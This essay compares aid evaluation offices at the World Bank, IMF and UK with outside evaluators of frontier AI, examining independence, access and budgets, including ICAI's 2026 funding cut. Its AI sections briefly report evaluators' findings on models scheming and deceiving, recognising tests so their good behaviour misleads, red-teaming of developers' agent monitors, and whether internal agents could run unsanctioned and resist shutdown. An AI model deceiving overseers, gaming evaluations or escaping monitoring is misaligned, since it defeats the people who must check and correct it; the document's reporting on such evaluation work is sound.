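# Designing independent AI evaluation bodies: lessons from aid evaluation offices

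## Aid evaluation offices and outside AI evaluators

An aid evaluation office judges whether a development agency's projects and policies achieved what the agency intended. Most donors have one. The office is usually part of the agency or close to it and is funded by the same public money, but the better-protected offices report to someone other than the executives whose work they evaluate.

Developers of artificial intelligence have begun to face similar scrutiny. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, let a few outside organisations test those models and check the companies' safety claims. These outside AI evaluators are new, and nobody has settled who should pay them, what they may see or whom they should answer to. Aid agencies have argued over the same questions for half a century and have left a long written record.

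### Why aid agencies evaluate

A town council that builds a bad school soon hears about it, because the parents who use the school also elect the council. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, traces many of aid's problems to the lack of such feedback, because taxpayers in the donor country never see the school they paid for and the families who do see it can't vote there.

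The gap changes how agency staff behave. A supervisor can easily check whether an official spent the budget on time, but finding out whether the children learned anything takes years, so officials focus on spending. Svensson cites interviews that Elinor Ostrom and colleagues conducted at Sida, the Swedish aid agency, in which only 2 percent of respondents said that promotion depended on how well a person's past projects had performed. In many of Sida's country departments, as much as 40 percent of the year's money went out in the last two months of the budget cycle. Svensson also studied 200 structural adjustment programmes, which are loans tied to economic reforms, and found no correlation between the share of promised money that donors paid out and the recipient's willingness to reform.

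Svensson concedes that most of this evidence is anecdote and case study, and the 2 percent figure reflects what staff believed about promotions, not who got them. But others have seen the same pattern. Monkam (2012), in *International donor agencies' incentive structures and foreign aid effectiveness*, calls the pressure to disburse the "Money-Moving Syndrome". A World Bank task force led by Willi Wapenhans, one of the Bank's vice presidents, reported in 1992 that the share of projects with major problems had risen from 11 percent to 20 percent in ten years. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *How the Wapenhans report came to change the World Bank*, the task force put much of the blame on an "approval culture" in which staff pushed over-optimistic projects through and neglected the risks. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted in 1994 that the Bank's own evaluation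 department had by 1992 been recording falling success rates for a decade.

Evaluation is meant to provide some of the accountability that is missing because aid recipients can't vote in the donor country. Svensson takes this argument from earlier work by Bertin Martens and colleagues, and adds two doubts. An agency that evaluates itself may prefer weak studies, since they make it hard to draw firm conclusions about its performance. And a good study will change little if nobody has to publish it or act on it. Svensson thinks an independent evaluation agency could ease both problems, but it would need some say in how projects are designed, because a serious study of a project's effects has to begin before the project does.

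### How an office judges a project

In an invented example, the World Bank lends a government the money for 200 village wells, which should give 50,000 people clean water. When the project closes, the Bank's project team writes a completion report and rates the outcome "satisfactory" because contractors drilled 196 of the wells. This is a self-evaluation, which *World Bank Group Evaluation Profile* (2016) describes as the job of the operational units responsible for the programme.

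A reviewer from the Bank's evaluation office then validates the report. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *FY27 Work Program and Budget and FY28-29 Indicative Plan* sets out the steps. Within 180 days, the reviewer reads the team's evidence, interviews the project team's last leader and rates the project afresh on the same criteria the team used. In the example, the reviewer notices that the team counted the wells drilled but not the people drinking from them, and that nobody surveyed the villages, so the reviewer lowers the rating by one step.

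Reviewers do this kind of validation at a desk, using the project file. They are good at catching claims that the evidence in the file doesn't support, but they have trouble detecting omissions. If half of a project's pumps broke in their second year and the team left that out, the reviewer will probably not find out.

In an independent evaluation, the office chooses the question and gathers its own evidence. For example, it might study rural water supply, compare wells in a dozen countries, send people to the villages, and find that pumps fail wherever no one has a budget for repairs.

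The World Bank's office used to make such visits for single projects as well. In 2017 these field reports covered about one-fifth of the portfolio, according to *The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group*, a guide by the Bretton Woods Project, a British organisation that monitors the Bank and the IMF. In fiscal year 2025 the office produced six reports on World Bank projects, a coverage of 3 percent, and in 2026 it discontinued them. It replaced them with "cluster evaluations", which use fieldwork to compare a small group of similar projects. Most individual World Bank projects now get the desk review but no visit from an evaluator.

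### Three offices

The World Bank's office is the oldest and largest of the three. It began as a small evaluation unit in 1970, when the Bank was shifting its focus from large infrastructure towards reducing poverty. The office's first Director-General recalled a Board meeting in the early 1970s at which an executive director asked how anyone would know afterwards whether a proposed set of farming projects had been worthwhile. On 1 July 1973 the Bank's president, Robert McNamara, turned the unit into the independent Operations Evaluation Department. Now named the Independent Evaluation Group, it has 119 staff and requested $50.0 million for fiscal year 2027. It also covers the Bank's private-sector arm and its insurer against political risk. For 2027 it expects to validate 315 completion reports on the Bank's lending to governments and about 190 self-evaluations of private-sector investments.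 It also plans 13 major reports, most of them on a theme or on the Bank's work in one country. Its Director-General reports to the Board of Executive Directors, who represent the member governments, and a committee of that Board oversees the work.

The International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, was the last of the international financial institutions to create such an office, opening its Independent Evaluation Office in 2001. The office has 18 staff positions and a budget of about $7.9 million for fiscal year 2026 (IMF Independent Evaluation Office, *Annual Report 2025*, 2025), and it operates "at arm's length" from the Fund's Executive Board. It writes a few long reports a year and has produced about forty since 2002. In one, which the Board discussed in December 2024, the office examined 38 unusually large lending arrangements and judged only about a third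 of the programmes successful. Another, on the Fund's climate work, came out in June 2026 (Bretton Woods Project, *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate*, 2026). Unlike its counterpart at the World Bank, the office has no large validation programme, and its terms of reference forbid it to interfere with current operations. Collyns and Loungani argue in *Independent Evaluation at the IMF* that producing few reports has an advantage, because the Board and staff give each one more attention.

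In 1992, an IMF staff task force proposed an evaluation office whose head would report to the Managing Director, who led the management that the office would evaluate. Some executive directors objected, and the plan lapsed. Between 1996 and 1999, the Board instead hired outside experts for three separate studies. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Independent Evaluation at the IMF* lists the problems with this approach. Because the Board picked both the topics and the experts, outsiders suspected it of avoiding sensitive subjects and critical people. The experts knew little about how the Fund worked internally, and nobody was left to follow up the findings once their contracts ended. By 2000, after the Fund's disputed handling of the East Asian financial crisis and with protesters at its annual meetings, both directors and management wanted a permanent office.

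The UK's Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI) has existed since May 2011 and is separate from the agencies it reviews. It covers all UK aid, whichever department spends it. Three commissioners lead it with the support of ten civil servants, and contracted consultancies do most of the research. According to ICAI's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026), it spent £2.6 million in the year to March 2026 and issued four publications, including reviews of UK aid to Sudan and of aid for the move to clean energy. ICAI reports to Parliament's International Development Committee, not to a minister. However, its money comes through the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, whose aid spending it reviews. Its programme budget fell by 40 percent in April 2026.

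All three offices serve two purposes that the OECD's Development Assistance Committee, a forum of donor countries, set out in its 1991 principles for evaluating aid. OECD's *Evaluating Development Co-operation* summarises these principles. The first purpose is learning, in which evaluators feed lessons from past projects into later ones. The second is accountability, which includes telling the public what its money achieved. So that evaluation could serve both purposes, the committee advised agencies to separate it from the managers who plan and deliver aid, and suggested a central unit that reports to the minister, the head of the agency or a governing board.

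Accountability and learning conflict. Staff speak more freely to someone who is helping them improve than to someone who may publish their mistakes, so an evaluator who wants candour has a reason to soften the verdict. Thomas Bernes chaired the group of IMF directors that recommended creating the Fund's evaluation office, and he later ran the office. He recalled that the directors united behind the idea because they wanted accountability and transparency, and that references to learning were added partly to satisfy other parties. Yet at a 2021 conference on the office, Bernes was among the panellists who wanted to preserve its existing strengths, and the panel urged it to keep favouring learning. The Fund's staff had accepted the office only slowly, as they came to believe it was there to help rather than reprimand them.

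### Who examines frontier AI

No AI developer has an equivalent of the World Bank's evaluation office, which has a fifty-year archive and reports to a board of governments. As of late 2026, several kinds of outside organisation do this work instead. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) and Apollo Research are specialist research organisations. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department. Commercial firms also sell testing and auditing, including Irregular, a security company that measures how well models can hack.

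These evaluators mostly produce model tests. Apollo Research looks for scheming, by which it means a model covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It puts models in staged situations where deception or sabotage would be to the model's advantage, and records what they do. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists sixteen such engagements between August 2024 and July 2026, twelve of them for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. In May 2025 Apollo found more strategic deception in an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 than in any frontier model it had studied before. In February 2026 it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In July 2026 it found no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison.

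AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, a problem with no close parallel in aid evaluation. Apollo reports that models increasingly recognise its scenarios as tests, and in May 2026 it measured the highest rate so far, in Meta's Muse Spark. When a model recognises a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will act in ordinary use.

METR also tests models. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. METR has also examined the companies themselves more closely than most evaluators have. Its staff have attacked the systems OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents, to see what those systems would miss. In October 2026 they assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic says it has given six METR staff access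 close to that of an employee.

A second kind of product, the review of a company's risk report, most resembles the validation of a completion report. The developer writes its own account of how dangerous a model is and why its safeguards suffice, and the outside evaluator checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR did this in 2025 for an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's own models. Such a review has the same weakness as the desk review in the wells example, unless the evaluator can also run tests or question staff.

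AI evaluators have also started to investigate incidents. METR has published a brief inquiry into how AI agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Like most aid evaluations, such inquiries examine something that has already happened, whereas most model tests take place before release.

In both fields, the evaluated body holds most of the information. The World Bank's reviewer begins with a report that the project team wrote. An AI evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model or read the logs of an incident has to get them from the developer. Often the evaluated body also controls some or all of the evaluator's resources. ICAI depends on the ministry it reviews for its budget and recruitment systems. Developers that partner with METR have supplied it with model access and tokens, the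 units in which companies measure and charge for a model's use. Government institutes don't depend on company money, but they still need the companies' models and records. Managers who dislike an evaluator's findings can therefore provide files more slowly next time or offer less access, without disputing the findings in public.

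## What independence means for an evaluator

If managers can delay an evaluator's access to files, the evaluator isn't fully independent, even if nobody tells it what to write, so a definition has to cover more than direct orders. A 2002 glossary from the OECD's Development Assistance Committee defines an evaluation as independent if the people who carry it out are "free of the control of those responsible for the design and implementation" of the project. The glossary adds freedom from political influence and organisational pressure, full access to information, and full autonomy in investigating and reporting. In *Reflections on Independence in Evaluation*, Boehmer, Fernandez Ordonez and Sharma compare this with a 2005 definition from the United Nations Evaluation Group, a network of UN evaluation units. The UN definition also requires that evaluators can send their reports directly to the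 right decision-makers, and it bars anyone who helped run a programme from evaluating it.

Taken together, these definitions mean roughly that an evaluator is independent of a body if that body can't decide what the evaluator examines, how it investigates, what it concludes or what it publishes, and can't reward or punish it for its findings. Independence in this sense is always from a particular body, and it comes in degrees. ICAI, whose budget comes through the ministry it reviews, is more independent in its reporting than in its funding.

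For AI, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition but also considers the influence of a second party, whoever supplies the computing power, testing tools and model access that an evaluation needs. It also requires that the evaluator can run and repeat its tests, and keep doing so over time. In the twelve African AI evaluation projects studied, evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the resources never had more than partial independence. That result follows partly from the definition, which already counts the ability to run tests as part of independence. But the definition covers an evaluator who is free to publish anything about a model it can no longer test, a case the aid definitions handle badly.

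### The four dimensions

The heads of the evaluation departments at the multilateral development banks founded the Evaluation Cooperation Group in 1995. The group's template for assessing an evaluation office draws on standards for government auditors and accountants and on aid agencies' own guidelines. It divides independence into four dimensions and lists what to check for each. Some of these checks appear here as questions.

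| Dimension | Some of the test questions |
|---|---|
| Organisational independence | Does the office sit outside the line management of the programmes it evaluates? Does it report directly to the head of the organisation or to the board? Can it reach the staff, records and project sites it needs? |
| Behavioural independence | Has the office published good reports that criticise the organisation's results? Can it send reports to the board without management restricting what they cover? Does it choose its own topics? |
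| Protection from outside interference | Can the office set the design, scope and timing of an evaluation without management interfering? Can anyone outside overrule its judgement about what belongs in a report? Do written rules keep management out of hiring and firing its head? |
| Avoidance of conflicts of interest | Do rules stop staff from evaluating programmes they once helped to run, or programmes where they are seeking a job? Do they cover family ties and financial interests? Must evaluators report their own prejudices? |

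The template lists a protected budget under behavioural independence, although a budget rule is part of how an organisation is set up. A clearer division would define structural independence as the protection written into an evaluator's mandate, budget, appointments and reporting line, and behavioural independence as its willingness to reach and state unwelcome findings. A 2016 UN Development Programme report, quoted by the online evaluators' community EvalForward, makes much the same distinction between "formal" and "substantial" independence.

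Anyone can check structural independence by reading the mandate, but checking behavioural independence means reading the reports. Boehmer and colleagues, who worked at the World Bank's evaluation office, cite several things that help it meet the behavioural criterion: the Board's approval of its budget and work programme, its separate budget, and its right to send reports to the Board without clearance from management. These are all rules that would protect a brave evaluator, but a timid one could work under them for years without writing anything that management objected to.

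Robert Picciotto, who once ran the World Bank's evaluation office, argues in *The Logic of Evaluation Independence and Its Relevance to International Financial Institutions* that the four dimensions depend on one another and that an office needs all of them. For example, he points out that conflicts of interest are frequent where organisational independence is missing.

### Fact, appearance and some near neighbours

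Another distinction, which Picciotto borrows from accountants, is between independence of mind and independence in appearance. Independence of mind is the ability to form an opinion without influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that the evaluator's objectivity had suffered. The IMF wants its evaluation office to have both. *The Institutional Role of Independent Evaluation*, a chapter in a book about the office, reports that the office's terms of reference call for independence "both actual and perceived".

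An evaluator can be independent without appearing so, or the reverse. Someone married to the project manager might write a scrupulous report that few people believe. An eminent professor with no visible ties might be hoping for a consultancy. In *Independence*, Lindkvist and Kennedy-Chouane (2024) describe a credible evaluation as one that readers can trust and do trust. Readers may reject a sound analysis because of who commissioned it, and they are then unlikely to use it. The accountants' test is tougher than asking people what they think, because the imagined outsider knows all the relevant facts, including any conflict of interest the evaluator has kept quiet.

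People often confuse independence, which concerns who has power over an evaluator, with impartiality, which concerns how the evaluator judges. An evaluator whom nobody can punish may still be prejudiced. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes AI evaluators and company employees who share professional and social networks and hold similar views about which AI risks matter. Cutting every financial tie would leave those relationships and views in place. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that designers should expect and manage bias, because organisational separation won't remove it.

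Credibility also requires competence. Boehmer and colleagues quote Ken Chomitz, an economist at the World Bank's evaluation office, as saying that an unbiased estimator can be the one with the biggest error. Similarly, an evaluator under no outside pressure can still get the answer badly wrong. Evaluators can also earn credibility in other ways, such as releasing their data so that critics can redo the analysis.

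### The argument for independence

The usual case has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Evaluators who depend on the body they judge shade their findings.
2. Shaded findings mislead the people who rely on them.
3. So whoever sets up the evaluation should remove the dependence.

The first premise describes a tendency, and plenty of evaluators resist it. A consultant who wants the next contract has an obvious motive not to, and *Prone to Pressure* (Social Science Space, 2016) describes surveys in several countries that found stakeholders pressing evaluators to change their results. But nobody has to apply pressure openly. Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker, who studies the AI industry, as arguing that researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure have reason to avoid findings that might make them lose access later, even if no one censors them.

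Shading can also happen before there are any findings. In the wells example, a manager who commissions a study of how many wells the contractors drilled will get an accurate, flattering answer that leaves out the broken pumps. So where an evaluation needs independence, Lindkvist and Kennedy-Chouane want the person who commissions it to be independent, as well as the person who carries it out.

The second premise holds even when readers know about the dependence, because they don't know how much to allow for it. They may discount an honest report as heavily as a slanted one, which gives evaluators less reason to be honest. Picciotto adds that misleading reports do more harm in public bodies than in private firms, where managers notice when unhappy customers switch to a competitor or shareholders sell. AI developers also have customers who can leave. But a customer who likes a model's answers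 learns very little about whether the model would deceive the people monitoring it, so the market gives a weak signal on the questions that outside AI evaluators study.

The conclusion requires the two premises and also the assumptions that removing the dependence would remove most of the shading and that removing it would do less harm than the shading does. The main objections are to one or both of these assumptions.

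### Objections and replies

3ie, an organisation that funds and promotes studies of what development programmes achieve, has published a commentary arguing that evaluators overstate the case for independence. The commentary says a separate office doesn't necessarily remove three causes of overly positive evaluations: weak study designs, the evaluator's hope of a renewed contract, and friendships between evaluators and programme staff. It recommends quality checks by external peer reviewers instead.

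The point about contracts is a better argument for independence. An evaluator who hopes for renewal depends on the client, and the remedy is to let someone else award the contract. 3ie is right about weak designs, since an independent office can run a bad study as easily as anyone. Peer review is the better remedy there, so long as the evaluated body doesn't pick the reviewers. Friendship is the hardest of the three problems to address. Conflict-of-interest rules can cover a marriage or a shareholding, but they do little about a friendship built over ten years.

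3ie also argues that independence reduces an evaluator's access and influence. Its commentator had evaluated World Bank programmes from both inside and outside the Bank, and found that far more documents were available from inside. Agencies also take their own evaluators' reports more seriously, because staff can dismiss outsiders as not understanding the place. The commentary's model is CONEVAL, a Mexican evaluation council that sat inside the Ministry of Social Development and reviewed the monitoring plans of the agencies running social programmes. Its director said being inside was far better because of the access and possible influence.

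He was defending the position of his own office. The World Bank comparison is also about whether evaluators work inside or outside an organisation, which is separate from whether they are independent. Boehmer and colleagues call the position of the Bank's evaluation office "independence within", since an evaluator there can see the documents without answering to the managers who wrote them.

Writing in a personal capacity, Lindkvist, who works at the evaluation department of Norad, Norway's aid agency, and Kennedy-Chouane, who works at the OECD, take a milder view. They treat independence as a spectrum and as a means to credibility, so the right amount depends on who will use the evaluation and for what. They argue that an evaluation needs independence when the people who commission it or carry it out seem to have a stake in the result and a different group will use it to hold someone to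 account. When a project team wants to learn from its own mistakes, involving the team may make the evaluation more credible than keeping it at a distance would.

This seems right but is hard to apply, because evaluations don't stay with their intended readers. A team's private review becomes public evidence once a minister quotes it. The evaluated body also has a reason to describe an awkward study as a learning exercise, since that lowers the standard of independence the study has to meet. By Lindkvist and Kennedy-Chouane's test, published assessments of frontier AI models are among the evaluations that need the most independence, because the developers have a large stake in the results and governments and the public rely on them. Testers hired to find bugs for a company's engineers need much less.

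Evaluators' biggest worry about independence is probably that distance makes their work worse. *The Institutional Role of Independent Evaluation* says that isolating evaluators reduces the chance that the people they judge will influence them. But remote evaluators also understand the organisation less well, so their findings are less useful and staff resist them more. Something like this happened at the IMF, where an outside panel concluded in 2013 that everyone's anxiety about compromising the evaluation office's independence, or appearing to, had strained its relations with staff and management and made it less effective.

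Picciotto concedes that a "name and shame" approach cuts evaluators off from decision-makers and from what staff know but haven't written down. But he argues that independence need not mean isolation. Evaluators need protection from management's control, and an office that the governing board funds and oversees can have that protection while working closely with the programmes. An outside consultant who depends on fees from management lacks it, despite being further from the programmes. In AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise defines third-party auditing as work based on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

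An independent evaluator needs some way to tell harmless contact from harmful contact. Lindkvist and Kennedy-Chouane borrow a distinction between influence, such as helping an evaluator find the right data, and pressure, which means using one's position to bias the result. The IMF's evaluation office uses a procedure in which the Fund's staff comment on drafts and the office alone decides whether to change anything. This allows expert correction, but it won't stop evaluators from softening a judgement out of friendship. Picciotto's design relies on a board that sits above management and is willing to protect the office, whereas outside AI evaluators mostly agree their terms with the developer itself.

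### Three cases

A manager who runs a programme to keep girls in school hires an outside consultant to evaluate it. The consultant has never worked for the agency and owes nobody there a favour, so the evaluation is external. But the manager wrote the questions, pays the fee and will choose who gets next year's contract. Lindkvist and Kennedy-Chouane cite work by Katharina Michaelowa and Axel Borrmann suggesting that a consultant's real independence depends on the market. A consultant with a dozen other clients can risk annoying the agency more easily than one who gets most of her income from it. Even a consultant with many clients answers only the questions in the contract. The arrangement may suit a manager who honestly wants advice, but it gives a parliament very little assurance about the programme.

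An evaluation office may have a budget that only the board can cut and a director who reports to the board, while most of its staff come from the lending departments for three years and expect to go back. On paper, such an office does well on the first three dimensions. The fourth bars staff from evaluating a programme while they are seeking a job with it, but that doesn't cover an economist who expects to return to the transport department in two years and hasn't yet applied. She knows who will decide on her next promotion, and this may influence her without anyone mentioning it. A rule against returning would deal with the problem, but the office would lose recruits who know how the lending departments work. Without the rule, its staff remain open to influence even though its budget and reporting line are structurally independent, so readers have reason to examine its transport evaluations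 closely.

Adan and colleagues would not call an AI evaluator independent if it could lose access to developers' models at any time, even if it took no money from the developers. They count a resource as the evaluator's own only if the provider can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. A philanthropic grant meets that condition, but free credits for using a company's models count only in part. The Evaluation Cooperation Group's template covers whether an evaluator has access to records and staff, but not how easily someone could take that access away.

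METR comes close to this case. It accepts no money from AI companies, only access and free tokens. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. METR used these to judge whether AI agents inside the companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could do so on a small scale but couldn't yet make the operation hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report, an arrangement METR calls an improvement on earlier ones. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without METR telling the public.

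METR says that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this shaped the design of the exercise and its choices about which redactions to contest. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment, but it stands by its conclusions. The disclosure is good evidence of behavioural independence, since an evaluator set on pleasing the companies would be unlikely to publish it. Readers now know which way the report may lean, but not how far. To fix that, the companies would have to give up the power to end access at will, at least until the assessment was finished.

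## Who pays, and who can cut the budget

Managers who can't cut off an evaluator's access may still be able to cut its funding. Judges are paid by the government whose cases they hear, but they can rule against ministers because no minister can lower an individual judge's pay after an unwelcome ruling. The common check of asking where the money comes from misses this protection. All three aid offices do badly on that check, since each is funded by an organisation it evaluates.

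It also matters who sets an evaluator's budget and who can cut it once work has begun. The World Bank and the IMF fund their own evaluators, but their boards, which sit above management, control the amount. In the UK, ICAI gets its money from the ministry it mainly reviews, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), which also sets the amount and can cut it.

| Office | Annual budget | Relative size | Who supplies the money | Who sets the amount and can cut it |
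|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank Independent Evaluation Group | $50.0 million requested for fiscal year 2027 | 0.91 percent of the World Bank Group's administrative budget (2026) | The Bank, its private-sector arm and its insurer | The Board of Executive Directors |
| IMF Independent Evaluation Office | $7.86 million for fiscal year 2026 | About 0.5 percent of the Fund's administrative budget | The Fund | The Executive Board |
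| ICAI | About £4 million for 2025-26, before a cut of about 40 percent | About 0.03 percent of UK aid | The FCDO | FCDO ministers |

The shares aren't directly comparable, because ICAI's is a share of all UK aid (about £14 billion in 2024), while the other two are shares of their institutions' running costs.

### Budgets that a board approves

The World Bank's evaluation office takes a three-year plan to two committees of the Board, one for development effectiveness and one for the budget. Managers at the three institutions that fund the office do not decide the size of its budget. In February 2024, more than two years before fiscal year 2027 began, the committees saw an indicative budget of $50.0 million for that year. The Bank itself would pay $38.5 million, its private-sector arm $10.6 million and its insurer $0.9 million.

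Even without cutting the budget, managers can still affect how it is spent. The World Bank's private-sector arm used to write self-evaluations for about 40 percent of its mature investments and now plans to write them for all of them. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group validates every self-evaluation, so it expects this work to grow from about 80 reports a year to about 300 by 2028. It estimates the extra cost at around $3 million over two years. It asked for $1 million and hopes to find the rest through cheaper validations and other savings. It also plans one major report fewer in 2027 than in 2026. The reform is a good one, and the office helped to design it, but it moves effort towards desk reviews and away from studies in which evaluators choose their own questions.

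The office's share of the Bank Group's administrative budget has also fallen, from 1.01 percent in 2018 to 0.91 percent in 2026. The IMF's office has faced a stricter limit, with no real budget growth since fiscal year 2011. A board can slowly weaken an evaluator by never raising its budget, which attracts fewer protests than a sudden cut.

In return, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office gets a budget it can plan around. Its money is separate from the Fund's, although the same financial controls apply. In fiscal year 2025, the office spent $7.18 million, about 6 percent less than its approved budget, mainly because some posts stayed vacant. The rules let it carry some unspent money into the next year. In late 2024, the Board also allowed it to use money for contractors to fund three permanent staff posts.

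The boards that fund the evaluation offices have a stake in the findings. Their directors approved many of the loans and policies that the offices evaluate, and some of the directors' governments would prefer not to have the reports. But each board has about two dozen members with different interests, so an evaluator who annoys a few of them can usually keep the support of the others. An evaluator paid by the minister who runs the programmes lacks this protection, because the minister has no colleagues who can outvote her.

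### ICAI's 2026 cut

The government had cut ICAI's funding before, by 15 percent in 2021, partway through a four-year settlement worth £15 million. According to Devex's *UK aid watchdog ICAI's funding cut by 15%, MPs say*, Sarah Champion, who chairs Parliament's International Development Committee, protested that the four-year spending ceiling was crucial to ICAI's operational independence. But a ceiling limits what an evaluator may spend without guaranteeing it a minimum.

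The next threat came at an International Development Committee hearing on 20 January 2026 (*Oral evidence*, 2026). David Mundell, a committee member, asked Baroness Chapman, the development minister, what she planned for ICAI's resources and remit. She answered that the ministry was spending about £5 million a year on ICAI and that she had to ask herself "whether that is the right use of that money". She thought ICAI's work was good and thorough, and said the ministry changed things in response, but she didn't think the work had raised public confidence in aid. Her options included leaving ICAI as it was, shrinking it, replacing it, and giving the job to the National Audit Office, which audits government spending.

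Melinda Bohannon, the FCDO director general who appeared beside her, was also ICAI's sponsor, the senior official responsible for the ministry's relationship with it. Although this made her ICAI's closest ally in the ministry, at least on paper, she listed other sources of scrutiny the ministry already had, such as internal audit and outside assessment of the evidence for each programme.

In *Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI)*, a letter to Champion dated 28 January, Chapman (2026) described weighing the benefits of funding ICAI against other uses of the same aid money. An evaluator will usually lose that comparison, because the vaccines that a few million pounds would buy can be counted, while the benefits of evaluation are small improvements spread across many programmes. British law requires the government to arrange independent evaluation of aid, but lets ministers choose the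 evaluator and how much to spend.

By the end of January, people across the aid sector feared that the government was about to close ICAI. Birkwood (2026) reported in *Ministerial rhetoric sparks fears over UK aid watchdog* that Chapman had written to Jillian Popkins, ICAI's chief commissioner, saying she had made no decision. Popkins then wrote several letters asking for more information. On 5 March the International Development Committee (2026) complained to Chapman that Popkins had heard nothing further.

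On 16 March the ministry gave notice of the cut, which took effect sixteen days later, on 1 April. On 19 March the Foreign Secretary confirmed in the House of Commons that ICAI would continue, and the ministry published its aid allocations for the next three years. In ICAI's *Government confirms continuing role for aid watchdog* (2026), Popkins welcomed the decision to keep ICAI but called the loss of resources significant. Because of the cut, ICAI had to drop some of the future reviews it had already agreed with the committee. It kept those on violence against women and girls, development partnerships, refugee host countries and the UK's role as a lender and investor.

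Champion objected partly on grounds of fairness. In her letter of 30 March (International Development Committee, *Correspondence to the Minister of State for International Development & Africa*, 2026), she compared ICAI's cut of over 40 percent, which covered staff as well as programmes, with staffing cuts of 15 to 25 percent in other parts of the FCDO. She also complained that the ministry hadn't consulted Popkins, despite assurances that it would.

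By June she was asking whether the changes complied with Cabinet Office procedures and with the FCDO's own agreement with ICAI. Her letter to two senior ministers, in the International Development Committee's *Correspondence to the Foreign Secretary and the Duchy of Lancaster* (2026), noted that the FCDO hadn't answered ICAI's requests for assurance on these points. She warned that waste and misuse of funds were now more likely to go undetected, and asked for a commitment to review the effects after a year.

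Chapman gave her main defence on 8 May, in the International Development Committee's *Correspondence from the Minister of State for International Development & Africa* (2026). She considered ICAI's reduction proportionate because UK aid was falling from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income. The arithmetic is right, since that is a fall of 40 percent. She had also told the committee in January that it would be odd to protect ICAI while cutting frontline services, which is a reasonable political point.

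The argument is weaker for evaluation. The cost of a review depends much more on how hard the question is than on how much the programme spends. ICAI paid its contractors £379,142 for the review of aid to Sudan, and halving the aid wouldn't have halved the number of files to read or people to interview. An agency closing programmes quickly may also need more scrutiny, because it is making many large decisions in a short time. And in August 2025, eight months before the cut, the government had widened ICAI's remit beyond aid spending to cover the UK's development partnerships, expertise and policy influence.

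### What the figures measure

The published figures for ICAI's budget differ, mostly because they measure different things. Chapman's £5 million was a mistake, which she corrected to about £4 million. Elmore, a junior minister, gave the 2025-26 allocation as £3.97 million in answer to a parliamentary question (*Independent Commission for Aid Impact*, 2026), and ICAI's annual report gives an approved total of £4.01 million. These are close enough to treat as the same budget. The £2.6 million in ICAI's accounts is what it spent that year.

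The size of the cut depends on which part of the budget is counted. ICAI's programme budget, which pays for research, fell by 40 percent. It is now £5.04 million over three years, an average of £1.68 million a year, and ICAI may request up to £2 million in any one year. The old programme budget must therefore have been about £2.8 million a year. ICAI reports that its separate budget for staff and running costs fell by more than 40 percent after inflation. Champion wrote in her June letter that staff costs alone would probably fall by nearly 50 percent after inflation, which is compatible with ICAI's figure. Her "40% overall" covers both budgets.

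Accounts of how much the ministry consulted ICAI also differ. Chapman wrote in January that ICAI had modelled several funding scenarios for the government's spending review. Champion wrote in March that the ministry hadn't consulted Popkins, and in June that it had consulted ICAI on the programme budget but not on staffing. ICAI probably had a chance to describe what various cuts would do, but no real say in choosing between them.

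The cut to research looks smaller when compared with actual spending. ICAI paid its contractors £1.45 million in 2025-26, less than the new average programme budget. But that was an unusual year. ICAI reports that uncertainty about its future and its dependence on the FCDO's recruitment system delayed its work. So the threat of a cut had already reduced what ICAI could do, and the resulting underspend made the old budget look larger than necessary. The staff cut may do more harm than the research cut, because ICAI's ten civil servants manage the contractors and check their work. Chapman offered to let ICAI spend some programme money on staff, but that would leave less for research.

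There is no good evidence that ministers were punishing ICAI. The government was cutting aid and its own staff at the same time, and Chapman praised ICAI's reports. On 12 March 2026, four days before the notice, ICAI published a critical review of how the government managed its aid spending target. The review found that departments didn't always base their allocations on shared priorities or evidence of value for money. Publishing it is some evidence of behavioural independence under pressure. But the next commissioners will know that the ministry can remove two-fifths of their budget in sixteen days, and that Parliament can object in writing but can't stop it. This may lead them to avoid topics that could antagonise the ministry.

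### Two offices that closed

Sweden opened an evaluation agency called SADEV in 2006, separate from the aid agency Sida, and closed it at the end of 2012. The government argued that SADEV hadn't produced enough useful evaluation to justify a separate agency. In 2013 the government replaced it with a smaller expert group, which became the Expert Group for Aid Studies and commissions much of its work from outside researchers.

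Australia's Office of Development Effectiveness also dated from 2006, but it was part of the government's aid agency and later of the foreign ministry. A committee with outside members oversaw its evaluations. The foreign ministry abolished both the office and the committee in 2020. It said this was part of a reorganisation around its new aid policy for the pandemic, and that other parts of the ministry would continue to do evaluations.

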